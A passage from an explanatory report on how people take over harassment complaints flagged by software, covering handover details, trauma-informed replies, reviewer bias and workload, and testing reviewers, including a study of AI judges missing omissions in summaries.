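| Reason for the flag | She describes a man's repeated behaviour and has asked for different shifts |
| What the software has said | An automatic reply at 09:14 with a link to the rota. It didn't mention the man |
| What is unknown | Who he is, whether he has power over her shifts, and whether she minds the walks |
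| Who may see it | The adviser and one named deputy, and nobody in the writer's department |
| Deadline | Before her late shift ends at 22:00 tonight |
| Authority | The adviser can change tonight's shift or pay for a taxi without asking her manager |

The reason for the flag should quote or describe her words without calling them harassment. A label such as "Possible harassment, 87%" would give the adviser a conclusion before she had spoken to anyone, and it could look like an official finding if the man's lawyer later obtained the record. The reason should also appear below the message, because it can influence the adviser as much as a summary can.

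An adviser who doesn't know what the software has already said may repeat its questions or contradict it. For example, if a chatbot has promised the writer that her message is anonymous, the adviser needs to know that before using the writer's name.

Limits on who may see the case have to cover notifications too. If a pop-up on a shared screen in the staff office reads "New complaint: walked to car after late shift", the man it is about could work out who wrote the complaint.

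The deadline should depend on the events described in the message, not on a general target such as two working days. An adviser who reads the message at five o'clock but has no authority to change the rota might have to ask the shift manager to do it, and the shift manager may be the subject of the complaint.

### Trauma-informed practice

Trauma-informed practice starts from the assumption that anyone may have been through something traumatic, and arranges the process so that it doesn't add to the harm. It doesn't require an adviser to diagnose anyone or to decide that an account is true. For the car park complaint, she might write:

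> "Thank you for your message about the rota. I've read all of it. You mentioned someone walking you to your car. You can phone or write if you'd like to tell me how you feel about that, and it's fine if you'd rather not. I don't report to anyone in your department. I'd have to tell someone else if I thought anyone was in danger, but I'd try to speak to you first."

The adviser says she has read the message, so the writer doesn't have to start again. In a badly run process, a complainant might have to tell her story to a chatbot, an adviser, a manager and an investigator. This can be painful, and it can damage the evidence because no two retellings are identical and the accused person may present the differences as lies. Some retelling is unavoidable, since an investigator needs details the first message lacks. It helps if one trained person takes a careful account and, with the writer's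 agreement, passes on the record.

The reply also lets her choose whether and how to talk. Later, she might also get to choose who interviews her, who comes with her and when to take a break. As with consent to an investigation, the employer can't always do what she wants, and it is better to say so early than to offer a choice and withdraw it.

The person who takes over a harassment complaint has to explain the limits of confidentiality before the complainant answers any questions. The explanation should also cover the software, for example who can read a chatbot's transcript and how long the employer keeps it.

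If she replies only about the rota, the adviser should sort it out, because someone who gets useful help with a small problem has more reason to come back with a larger one.

Trials of this approach in workplace complaints seem to be scarce, and the case for it rests largely on professional experience. However, most of it requires few resources, and an adviser who explains confidentiality clearly or avoids repeating questions does not disadvantage the accused person, who should also get clear explanations.

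### The limits of the people who take over

People are often inconsistent even without software. The participants who checked emissions figures were right only about two-thirds of the time, even though the task had objective answers. Complaints are harder to judge, and the researchers and annotators who labelled harassment in earlier studies often disagreed.

A second reader can catch disclosures that the first misses. If each of two readers recognises 60% of indirect disclosures and their misses are independent, together they will recognise $1 - 0.4^2$, or 84%. The misses won't be independent if both read the same misleading summary first. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is.

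A human reviewer may also fail to remove bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions about defendants with or without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. In a complaints team, an adviser who already thinks a cleaner is exaggerating could take a low severity score as confirmation.

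Overloaded staff are less likely to read carefully. False alarms are partly responsible for the overload, and software that drafts replies can add to it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts. They used only 19.4%, and the software had also written drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in such drafts can leave doctors with more editing. An employer could have the software draft a reply only when an adviser asks for one.

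Reading about abuse all day can be distressing, and more accurate software could make this worse. Suppose an adviser reads six flagged comments an hour. At the precision of 8.3% in the earlier survey example, she reads a real disclosure about once every two hours. If a better filter raises precision to 50%, she reads three disclosures an hour. The employer might then cut the team because there is less to read, and the remaining advisers would spend nearly all their time on the worst cases.

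Wang, Zhu and colleagues raise a similar concern about workers who only take over failed AI chats. They expect these specialists to notice trouble earlier but risk emotional exhaustion, though they didn't measure exhaustion. Sensible precautions include mixing escalated cases with ordinary work, limiting how many an adviser handles each day, and giving advisers a colleague outside the case to talk to without naming anyone. The daily limit requires enough staff, or the people who wrote in will wait longer.

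A reviewer who reports to the accused person, or is friends with him, shouldn't read the complaint. Software can check an organisation chart for reporting lines, but only if the accused person is identified, and the car park complaint doesn't name the man. The safe default is therefore to send every disclosure outside the writer's department. A chart doesn't show friendships, so advisers should have to declare them, and the writer should be able to ask for someone else without giving a reason. In a firm of 12 people where the owner reads everything, this means paying someone outside the firm.

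### Testing the reviewers

An employer can test its reviewers by adding a few invented complaints to the queue, with summaries that leave out the disclosure. Staff should know that this happens, but not when. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, they miss about three in ten, and the employer should account for those misses when deciding which texts a person needs to read.

If a second model checks the summaries instead, it may miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on medical notes written from transcripts. The judges scored pairs of notes that differed by a single error. When the error was something added or altered, they scored the faulty note lower 79–94% of the time, depending on the design. When it was an omission, they did so only 50–63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

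Rewording the question or taking votes among several answers didn't give usable results. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking whether each one appeared in the note helped. The better of two versions found 36.9% of the faulty notes and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the good ones, which is an improvement but still misses most omissions.

People may have an advantage in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. The same method may also help people, although this study didn't test it on them. An adviser could underline each thing the writer says another person did, then look for each one in the summary.
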